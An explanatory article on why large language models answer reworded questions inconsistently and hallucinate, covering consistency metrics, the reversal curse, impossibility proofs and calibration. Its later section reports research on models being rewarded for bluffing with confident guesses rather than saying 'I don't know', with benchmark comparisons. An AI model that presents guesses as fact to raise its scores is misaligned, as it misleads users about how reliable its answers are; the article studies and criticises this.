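# Semantic Consistency and Self-Monitoring in Large Language Models

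## What semantic consistency and self-monitoring mean

A large language model is semantically consistent if it gives answers with the same meaning to questions with the same meaning, and changes its answer when the meaning of the question changes. Self-monitoring means that a model tracks its own knowledge, errors or internal states. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from a very large body of text and write new text in reply to what a user types. People consult them about medicine, law and money, and companies have them draft code and then review their own drafts. A user who gets a different answer after rewording a question cannot tell which answer to believe, and a review is of little use if the model misses its own mistakes.

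### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook's example, the model receives the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the".

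When a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", the chat software places the question after any earlier messages and the system prompt, a block of the developer's instructions that the user does not see. It splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of at least several hundred numbers. Each layer of a neural network then recomputes every list based on the preceding text. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The network uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ideally, the first token of "Canberra" gets most of the probability. The software chooses a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The model does not look up the answer at any step unless the developer has connected a search engine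 or another tool.

During a conversation, a model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can process at once. In current models, this window can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Conversations don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends.

The software can pick tokens by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by random decoding, which draws from the distribution. In random decoding, a token with a probability of 0.15 comes up about 15 times in 100, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. Random decoding is the obvious reason why a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, but answers can vary under greedy decoding too. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism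 in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, shows that a tiny difference in an early token can make the rest of a long answer very different. Researchers therefore need to know how much answers vary when the wording stays the same before they can attribute a different answer to a change in wording.

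Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

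Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. The model first trains on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and finally it is rewarded for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. In one of their preference pairs, the preferred reply explains malaria and the rejected reply is "I don't know what malaria is." The last stage produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are ordinary tokens generated in the same loop, and they become part of the context on which the final answer depends.

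### One question, four failures

A paraphrase rewords a question without changing its meaning. "Which Australian city is the country's capital?" is a paraphrase of the original question about Australia, so a model that answers "Canberra" to the original and "Sydney" to the paraphrase is semantically inconsistent. Semantic consistency also requires a model to change its answer when a change in meaning calls for it. "Which city was Australia's capital in 1920?" looks much like the other two questions, but the answer is Melbourne, where parliament sat until 1927. A program that printed "Canberra" whenever a question contained the words "Australia" and "capital" would pass a test made up only of such paraphrases.

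A model contradicts itself when it makes statements that cannot all be true. For example, it might name Canberra as Australia's capital in its first paragraph and Sydney in its third. A reader who doesn't know the capital can still see that at least one of these statements is wrong. Contradictions can also be less direct, as when a model says that Canberra is the capital and that parliament sits in the capital, but then denies that parliament sits in Canberra.

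Drift is a gradual departure from earlier facts, instructions or commitments over a long text or conversation. For example, a user planning a holiday might ask that every day trip start from the capital. The first trips the model suggests leave from Canberra. Twenty messages later they leave from Goulburn, a town on the road to Sydney, and by the end the model is recommending ferries across Sydney Harbour. The model has stopped following the instruction, though it may never have said anything false about the capital.

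A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as the claim, made with no sign of doubt, that Sydney has been Australia's capital since 1901. Jurafsky and Martin use the word for factually incorrect text, especially invented people and facts, while researchers who study summaries often use it for text that contradicts the document being summarised. The definition used here covers both but excludes a wrong guess that the model labels as a guess.

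### Consistency and truth

Two incompatible answers to one question cannot both be right, so inconsistency is evidence of error. But a model can also be consistently wrong, for example by naming Sydney as Australia's capital however the question is worded. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, was asked five times how many full stops are in the string ".!..!..!". The correct answer is 5, but GPT-4o answered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so a majority vote would have discarded its only correct answer. Both models are long superseded, but the logic of the example does not depend on them.

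It is just as possible to be inconsistent and right on average. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, ask a model several versions of each multiple-choice question and compare different ways of scoring the result. Average accuracy is the share of all versions the model gets right. Majority voting gives credit for a question if the model's most frequent answer to it is correct. The strictest score gives credit only if the model gets every version right. Two invented models with ten versions of each question show how far the scores can part:

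| | Right on 7 of 10 versions of every question | Right on all versions of 70% of questions, wrong on all versions of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 70% |
| Every version right | 0% | 70% |

Both models are equally likely to be right when asked once, but a person who can ask ten times in different words should prefer the inconsistent one, because its errors show up as disagreement and taking the majority answer corrects them. Rephrasing the question does not help when the consistent model is wrong.

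These scores all reward correctness. A different family of measures looks only at whether the answers match each other. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) uses a formula that Raj and colleagues introduced in 2022, where *Y* is the set of answers *y* to *n* paraphrases of one question:

$$\mathrm{Cons}_{sem}(Y)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s(y_i,y_j)$$

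The function *s* scores how similar two answers are in meaning, usually with the help of another language model, and the formula averages that score over all pairs. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) offers an alternative measure, the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem either both right or both wrong. If *s* runs from 0 to 1, the model that always says "Sydney" scores 1 on both measures but 0 on the strict score in Cavalin and colleagues. If it alternates between "Sydney" and "Perth", the pairwise score drops, but the alternative measure stays at 1 because both answers are wrong. A figure for "consistency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures it reports.

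*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of work published from 2019 to 2025, found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers wrote a definition to fit their own experiment, others used a very broad one or gave none, and some of the definitions contradict each other. The review separates logical consistency, which includes treating a statement and its negation as opposites and drawing the conclusions that follow from statements already accepted, from informal kinds such as holding to the same moral values across similar situations. It classes semantic consistency, the rule that inputs with the same meaning should get the same output, as logical. Methods also vary. Some researchers reword the question, while others repeat it verbatim and sample several answers, which at a high temperature can make a model look less consistent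 than it is in normal use. Most studies relied on automatic scoring alone, and the overwhelming majority were in English.

Novikova and colleagues note that a consistent model may be factually wrong. More recent evidence suggests that consistency and accuracy can conflict. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce an output with a given property and then judge whether the output had it. The models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more medical errors that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. Ten models is a small sample, and a correlation in one medical dataset does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to treat consistency as a proxy for accuracy.

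### Three kinds of self-monitoring

Saying that a model "knows" or "notices" something is shorthand, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, and is not a claim that it understands or experiences anything. People use "self-monitoring" for at least three abilities that need separate tests.

One form of self-monitoring is estimating whether one can answer a question correctly. A model asked for the capital of Australia may give a confidence level with its answer, or it may abstain (decline to answer). Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. But a model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call the ability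 to make that distinction sensitivity.

Finding one's own mistakes is a different task, because the model has to judge an answer it has already given. A model that wrote "Sydney" with full confidence might still notice the error on rereading, but it might also reject "Canberra" when that answer was correct.

The remaining ability is reporting internal states, such as whether "Canberra" was a close second when the model chose "Sydney". Researchers count such a report as introspection only if the model accesses the state itself rather than inferring it. A model that rereads its own hedged sentence and infers that it must have been unsure is making an inference that an outside reader could also make.

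The vocabulary comes from psychologists such as John Flavell and Thomas Nelson, who studied metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, in human learners. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes it as a loop of monitoring and control. In monitoring, a person judges how a task is going, for example by a feeling of knowing an answer they cannot recall. In control, the person acts on that judgement, perhaps by rereading a chapter before an exam. The idea became more common in language-model research from 2023, but the survey finds no clear definition of it in that field. Some authors use "metacognition" even when a model merely revises an answer after feedback. Sceptics hold that the behaviour is only patterns copied from human text.

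A model can do well at a task but monitor itself badly. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on digit manipulation in which long chains of reasoning improved the model's answers but worsened its judgement of them. Self-monitoring is also hard to measure. When researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the replies fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. The survey also describes a comparison of two standard scores for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Only one corrects for how good the model is at the task, and the two scores ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders.

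### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these failures. The first is that models learn to continue text plausibly, which is not the same as learning to keep their statements true and compatible. The second is that training and grading reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". The third is that the model often has the right information in its hidden states, but whether that information reaches the answer depends on the wording and the context. The fourth is that a test with a careless paraphrase, a wrong answer key or an unreliable LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) can make a sound model look faulty or hide a real fault.

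## The view that text prediction itself causes the failures

Pretraining rewards a model only for the probability it assigns to the next token. Some researchers think this is enough to explain why models contradict themselves and make things up. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) says language models are "trained to predict what humans would write and not what is true". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) says this training "rewards local coherence, not logical entailment", so a falsehood that appears often enough on the web becomes a likely continuation. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues don't expect better engineering to remove the problem, because they argue that "LLM failures scale with capability".

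### Two wordings, two separate predictions

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) sets out the standard training objective, which amounts to:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{d\in D}\ \sum_{k}\ \log P_w(d_k\mid d_1,\dots,d_{k-1})$$

Here *w* is the model's weights, *D* is the collection of training texts, and *d* with the index *k* is the token at position *k* of text *d*. Training adjusts the weights to maximize this sum. Each term concerns one token, given the earlier tokens of the same text. No term compares the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer to "Which Australian city is the country's capital?", so training does not directly penalize a model for answering them differently.

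Suppose that a model considers only two answers and gives them these invented probabilities:

| Wording | Canberra | Sydney | Answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | 0.55 | 0.45 | Canberra |
| "Which Australian city is the country's capital?" | 0.48 | 0.52 | Sydney |

The probability of the right answer fell by only seven percentage points, but the greedy answer changed. Under random decoding, the rewording would barely affect how often answers match. Two answers to the first wording would match 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), and one answer to each wording would match 49.8% of the time. If Canberra's probabilities had been 0.95 and 0.88, the same seven-point drop would not have changed the greedy answer. Small effects of wording therefore matter most when the top two answers are almost equally likely.

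Developers can add the missing comparison. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a training method for models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images. One part of the training objective penalises the distance between the model's probabilities for a question and for its paraphrase. A model could avoid that penalty by answering "yes" to everything, so a second part rewards correct answers. The distance, measured as the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, is only about 0.01 for the Australian example because the two distributions are similar. Raising Canberra's probability well above one half under both wordings would do more to prevent the flip than bringing the distributions slightly closer.

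The argument from the objective is incomplete, however, because a model can become consistent without any term that rewards consistency. The same weights process both wordings of a question, and a model that represents them in a similar way can use what it learns from one to predict the answer to the other. Writing one token at a time does not prevent consistency either, since the probability of each word given the preceding words can describe any speaker, including a perfectly consistent one.

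On the other hand, good prediction sometimes requires inconsistency. If people who use a certain wording tend to get the answer wrong, an accurate predictor of their text will get it wrong too. Mohsin and colleagues similarly argue that when sources conflict, the model learns both versions, and the prompt's framing influences which one it produces. Some critics add that a text predictor has no persistent subject to hold a belief from one answer to the next. Still, the objective only permits inconsistency, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it training produces.

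### The reversal curse

The best-known experiment of this kind varies whether a name or its description comes first in a sentence. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, so that they could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The researchers used 30 facts with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. They also included facts about other invented people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

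They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, which means that they continued its training on a small, specialised set of texts. Finally, they asked about the facts in new wordings, using greedy decoding. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave the exact answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
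| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Part of the difference between 50.0% and 96.7% arises because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The zeros are harder to explain this way, because when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models, a different model family and a much larger set of sentences did not help.

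The failure disappeared when the researchers put the fact in the prompt. Given three worked examples as well, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights reversed 100% of the name-first facts and 96.67% of the others. The model can copy the missing name from a fact in its prompt, whereas a fact learned in training exists only as a change in the weights. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that this change is "myopic". Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A, and the adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to produce A after B.

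They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences were in GPT-4's training data, and the company may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals.

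The reversal curse is a failure to draw a conclusion rather than a change of answer between two wordings of the same question, because a reversed question is not a paraphrase. Some sentences should not be reversed. "Canberra is a city" does not mean that any city is Canberra, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that careless tests may reward models for reversing such sentences.

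Many researchers took the reversal curse to be an inherent limit of models that predict text from left to right, a stronger claim than later work supports. The training objective does matter. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama, an ordinary next-token predictor. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare, but that training on texts in both directions helps. But Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept a left-to-right model and changed only its training data. Their billion-parameter model went from almost no correct reversals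 to 50%.

It is less clear whether such remedies lead a model to store a fact and its reverse as one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training objectives that let a model learn from context on both sides of a word. Models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the entity they would later have to name. Their hidden states suggested that they had stored the forward and reverse facts as separate entries. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests a related cause, that a model represents the same concept inconsistently and entangles it with others. The designs that overcame this problem in its experiments relied on heavy human guidance specific to the reversal task.

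The reversal curse is much milder in recent large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia that the model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the missing name or detail. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the passage and 74% of those that reversed it. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any model and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only in recalling it.

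That conclusion may be too generous. Suppose a model has learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and is asked which band played its first gig there. If Oasis is among the options, the model can go through the bands and recall where each one started, which is the direction it learned. A model that reasons in writing could do the same by listing candidates and checking them. Wikipedia facts may also appear elsewhere in the training data in the opposite order, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order in which their facts appeared. The smaller gap shows that the curse now does less harm in practice, but a single sentence may still teach a model only one direction.

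The contrast between learned facts and facts in the prompt has held up better. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used new datasets whose facts were absent from pretraining, and found that models can generalise better from facts in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them. It proposes adding inferences that models make in context to the fine-tuning data. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text now includes more of what follows from each fact.

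### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). The paper grew out of a dispute among language researchers, which the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces to a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system that sees only form gets one side of this relation and has no way to learn the other.

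Their main illustration is a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk well enough because it has seen plenty of it. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it cannot work out useful advice. Its replies make sense, when they do, because the person reading them supplies the meaning.

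The main reply, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill in 2022, rejects this account of meaning. They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. Someone can know a good deal about what "postage stamp" means from its relations to letters, payment and the post office, and text is full of such relations. If they are right, a text predictor can learn a large part of meaning even without the connection to objects in the world. Bender and Koller could answer that relations among symbols are still only form, so the dispute is largely about what "meaning" should cover.

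Their argument also has limited force against current chatbots, because they do not learn from form alone. Many train on images as well as text, and post-training adds human preferences and rewards for answers that pass a program's checks. They can also give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though a defender of the argument would point out that they have read far more about bears than the octopus had.

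People use "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which Australian city is the country's capital?" in similar contexts and follow them with the same answer, so a system could learn from form alone that the two belong together, even if it had no idea what a city is. Bender and Koller's argument, if correct, would show that such a system does not understand its answers, but it would not show that the system will answer paraphrases inconsistently.

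### Proofs that some errors must occur

Some researchers have tried to prove that no training method can eliminate hallucination. The best-known proof is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a computable function, a procedure that turns any input text into an output in a finite number of steps. They assume that every question has exactly one right answer, that some computable function gives all these answers, and that the model learns about that function only from example questions paired with their right answers. A model hallucinates, in their sense, if at every stage of training it gets at least one of the infinitely many possible questions wrong.

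The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. First, make a numbered list of all the models under consideration, counting each stage of training as a separate model. Then make a numbered list of all possible questions. Finally, choose the right answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. In this small example, the bold entries are the ones that the choice contradicts:

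| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **red** | red | blue |
| Model 1 | blue | **blue** | red |
| Model 2 | blue | red | **red** |
| Right answer | blue | red | blue |

Every model is wrong at least once, however long the lists are. Each model is wrong infinitely often if the right answer to question *k* differs from the answers of every model numbered *k* or lower. Model 2, for example, is then wrong on question 2 and every question after it. Larger models and more training data don't help, because the list already includes the resulting models. Mohsin and colleagues give a similar argument, but their proof of infinitely many errors contains a slip. It assigns question *k* to model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always model *k*, so only one question is designed to make each model fail.

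An obvious objection to the proof is that its right answers are constructed to make the models fail, unlike facts such as Australia's capital. Xu and colleagues therefore also point to ordinary tasks that are too large for any current model, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. At length 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings. Mohsin and colleagues use the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish running. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could write down the right answers for those programs and check that list before consulting the model. Together, the list and the model would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Such a model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

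None of this gives an error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but show that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still make errors as rarely as one likes. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many, but users will get a wrong answer only about once in every million times they ask.

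Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data drawn from the questions that users actually ask, a suitable algorithm can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. The algorithm in their proof memorises answers to short questions and returns an empty string for anything it has not stored. It is impractical for a chatbot because the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof still shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain why a model makes errors often. The explanation has to come from the model's data, its training or the computation available to it. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala separately prove a statistical lower bound on errors, but under different assumptions.

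The proofs also do not rule out a model that avoids hallucination by abstaining. Under the formal definition in Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it differs from the one right answer. They drop this definition in their discussion, where they write, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." They add that once a model answers a question outside its training data, there is some possible set of right answers on which it is wrong. But the answer may well be right in the actual world. A program that stored a verified list of capitals and said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, though it would be of little use for other questions.

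The halting proof has the same limit, because it allows only the answers yes and no. A program could avoid ever being wrong by running the code for an hour, answering "yes" if the code finishes, and abstaining otherwise. The proofs rule out a model that answers every question and is always right. They don't establish how many questions a model could answer if it abstained whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

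Xu and colleagues also say that their general theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, such as from a database or search engine. Mohsin and colleagues, however, hold that looking things up can reduce hallucination in particular domains but cannot eliminate it everywhere.

### What the view predicts for better models

If the training objective causes the failures, larger models should improve unevenly. On well-known facts, more training should raise the right answer's probability far above one half under every ordinary wording, so the model should rarely change its answer. Failures should persist where the training text is thin, contradictory or always states the facts in the same order. They should become less common where developers change the objective, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or penalising disagreement between paraphrases. If models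 became equally consistent on rare and common facts without any such change, that would count against this view.

Mohsin and colleagues make the bolder prediction that larger models "fail more confidently". If they are right, models should become more confident in their wrong answers as they improve. A model that became better at abstaining when it was about to be wrong would be evidence against them. The diagonal proofs, by contrast, are compatible with any error rate above zero, so measured error rates cannot be evidence for or against them.

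## The view that training rewards confident guessing

A second explanation for hallucination is that developers and test designers reward models for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

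Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and a revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The four researchers argue that pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements even if its training text contains none, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from saying "I don't know."

### From judging statements to generating them

The first part begins with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task that looks easier than writing. A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, and the training text is assumed to contain only valid ones. In the test, half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify these items, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability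 is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items it misjudges. |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model generates a text from the set it accepts and the probability that a text from that set occurs in the training distribution.

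The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can fail the test. The first is to accept errors. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share. The second is to reject valid texts. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected texts about as much probability in total as they have in the training distribution. But it gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so nearly all the remaining probability must fall on errors.

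A single birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose the only plausible texts are 365 statements, each giving a different birthday for the same person, and the date was not in the model's training data, so the model gives each statement a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. This is correct for every false statement but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test. The misjudged share is therefore 1/2, and δ is 0 because the model accepts nothing. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

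A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If "I don't know" counts as a valid text and the training text always states the date, the model accepts only "I don't know", which it always produces and which never occurs in the training text. δ is therefore 1, and the bound drops below zero.

But pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ measures how steeply the training loss changes when the probabilities of all the accepted texts are scaled together. If δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally make that change. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration, though it concerns the model's internal probabilities rather than any confidence it states in words. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, as GPT-4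 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

The bound applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time. They therefore attribute errors to the statistics of learning from a limited sample.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known consequence is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

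Facts seen only once matter because they can be used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, by a method Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the birthday statements collected so far concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of the statements still to come will concern people who have not appeared yet. A model could memorise a birthday it has seen once, but it can only guess the birthdays of people it has never seen, and a guess is right one time in 365.

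The theorem in Kalai and colleagues assumes that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the others. With a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

*N* is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the formula uses its smallest value across questions. Err and δ mean the same as before, except that questions now come up as often as they do in the training distribution.

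Suppose that *N* is 100 million and that 20 million of the examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 0.2. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The model must therefore get at least 18% of answers wrong, minus δ. With the same singleton rate but only one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand there is none. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate close to the lower bound, about 20% when *N* is 100 million.

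Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. But a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Few references to books and articles should be singletons, because authors, publishers and libraries repeat them, yet invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being a poor fit for the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their other example of poor fit is counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few multi-letter tokens, and it answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds the word contains. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

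These additions make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because one can explain almost any error after the fact by saying that the model is a poor fit. The singleton result, by contrast, gives a number that one can check, and Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely support it.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays it never saw, and the second part of the argument explains why it has not done so reliably. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that abstains when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

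Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some invented facts might earn 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence training because developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by the resulting scores. A method that made a model more honest but lowered its accuracy would look like a step backwards.

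The scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, make the problem concrete:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower only because it declined to guess.

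### Grading with a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. An answer with probability *q* of being right then has this expected score:

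$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The score is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. Take a model that is 60% sure of an answer. Under ordinary grading, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and abstention earns 0, so the model should guess. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The guess now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. The table gives the expected score of answering at other levels of confidence:

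| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Exams such as the American SAT penalised wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing stating the penalty in the test and applying it in the main benchmarks. They think another specialised hallucination test would do little while the scores that developers advertise still reward guessing.

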